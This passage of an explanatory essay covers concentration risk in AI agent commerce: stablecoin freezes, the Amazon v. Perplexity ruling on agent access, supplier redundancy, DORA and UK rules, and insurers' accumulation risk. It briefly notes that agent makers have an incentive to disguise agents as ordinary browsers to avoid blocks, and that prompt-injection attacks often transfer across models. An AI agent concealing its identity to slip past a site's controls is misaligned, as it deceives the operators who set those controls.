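x402 did not exist when USDC fell to $0.87. If the same thing happened now, a traveller with $10 in her agent's wallet would be short by $1.30 for a weekend. A seller could lose more, because software that treats one USDC as one dollar would keep selling $1,000 worth of data for coins worth $870, and agents could keep buying at that discount until somebody changed the prices.

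Circle can also block an address, so that nobody can move the USDC held there. In August 2022 it froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, after the US Treasury sanctioned the service. The Treasury lifted those sanctions in March 2025. Freezing is useful against thieves, but mistakenly freezing a wallet that funds a thousand agents would stop all of them.

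USDC's software also lets Circle pause all transfers in an emergency. An intruder who got the key to that function could stop nearly every x402 payment without stealing any money. Open protocols don't remove this power, because it is built into the currency.

### Who may enter the shop

Some shared components determine which agents can take part. A content delivery network can block an agent from every website it protects. If Visa removed an agent from its approved list, every merchant relying on that list would stop recognising it. A large shop has similar power over its own site. Owners can use this power to keep out thieves or competitors, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which they are keeping out.

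Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested how far US law supports that power. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account at the customer's request. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke the site's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's response that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that threatened its advertising and upselling.

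On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the western states threw out the order that Amazon had won in March. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes their reasoning:

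1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.
3. Perplexity's servers therefore never connect to Amazon's.
4. The assistant is a tool and not a person, so the person accessing Amazon's computers is the customer.

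Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

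Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter, according to MLex's (2026) summary of the filing. On 10 September the court rejected the request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the appeals court sent it back to the lower court.

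The ruling doesn't give every agent a right to access every online shop. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court ruling on how this law applies to agents, so courts elsewhere in the country may still disagree. The judges also relied on how Comet works. If the traveller's agent runs in its provider's data centre, the provider's computers connect directly to the hotel's, and step 3 doesn't apply. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service.

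A shop can still use technical means to block agents it recognises. This gives makers a reason not to identify their agents, since one that signs its requests is easy to block and one that looks like an ordinary browser may get in. Amazon's security argument has some force, because a shop can't tell whether hostile text has misled an outside agent. But a shop that competes with the agent's maker also has a commercial reason to refuse it. Outsiders could better judge why a shop had refused an agent if the shop published its entry conditions and applied them to its own agents too.

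### The case for sharing components

A large supplier can afford specialist security staff and can repair a fault once for everybody. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide without its customers having to do anything. By contrast, copies of the malicious Postmark connector that people had already installed kept working after its developer deleted it. Having many suppliers doesn't guarantee good security, since Wang and colleagues found flaws at every x402 payment company they tested.

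However, a supplier that can repair every copy at once can also break them all with a faulty update. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but people had to repair many machines by hand. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits this risk without requiring a second supplier, and in Nagaraj and Lee's formula, it reduces common exposure.

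Large suppliers also attract more attackers. Nagaraj and Lee argue that if an attack takes the same resources however many agents share the target, each additional agent makes the attack more worthwhile. The supplier's security budget may also grow, so it isn't clear from theory alone whether its customers end up safer.

Open standards such as MCP make it easier to change suppliers, but a business needs to set up and test the alternative before an outage begins. Even then, many other businesses may switch at the same time. AWS's recovery stalled because too many servers needed reconnecting at once, and a smaller model provider could have similar trouble if all of a larger provider's customers moved to it in the same hour.

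A second supplier helps less if it can fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for only 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as the same cloud provider, both are down at the same time for about nine and a half hours.

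A second model probably helps even less against hostile text, because in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too. A second supplier also means another contract, another set of credentials that could leak, and twice as many updates to test. Shelby suggests that firms sort their AI suppliers by how critical the service is and how easily they could replace the supplier. By those criteria, a bank should have a backup for checking payments that it has practised using, while the traveller can do without a street-noise report for a day.

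### What regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their systems, report serious incidents and manage the risks from their technology suppliers. Shelby explains that an AI system counts as technology under these rules if it supports a financial service, so a bank must also manage the risks from its model provider.

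DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. They can demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations and fine a supplier that doesn't cooperate. They published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. It named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic.

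In the UK, financial firms must identify their important services, set the longest disruption they could tolerate for each one, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. A 2023 law also allows the Treasury to designate "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators published the rules for these suppliers in November 2024. In July 2026 Shelby wrote that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

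Shelby's main criticism is that limits on the length of a disruption don't catch silent degradation. If a bank's model approves the wrong payments all week but never goes offline, the disruption lasts zero hours. Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat the service as failed.

Both regimes apply to finance, so in the Lisbon booking they cover the traveller's bank and payment provider, but not the hotel or the travel company. They also deal with continuity of service, so they wouldn't help an agent's maker that had been shut out by a shop.

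### What insurers do about many claims at once

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one event will cause many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses against agent failures, each with a 1% chance of a €10,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay €100,000 a year. If the failures are independent, €200,000 will cover the claims in nearly every year. If all the businesses depend on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €10 million in one year out of a hundred, and each additional customer who depends on that model adds €10,000 to the loss in the bad year.

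Trout and colleagues also raise this danger, and some insurers have responded to it by trying to limit their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude some AI liabilities from their policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

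Insurers have more experience with cloud outages, though their estimates are still rough. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses from the October 2025 AWS outage at between $38 million and $581 million. Policies for lost business often start paying only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours, which lowers the total by excluding short outages. Such policies suit services that stop working, but a business whose agents book the wrong rooms for a month because of a flaw in a model that stays online may have no interruption to claim for.
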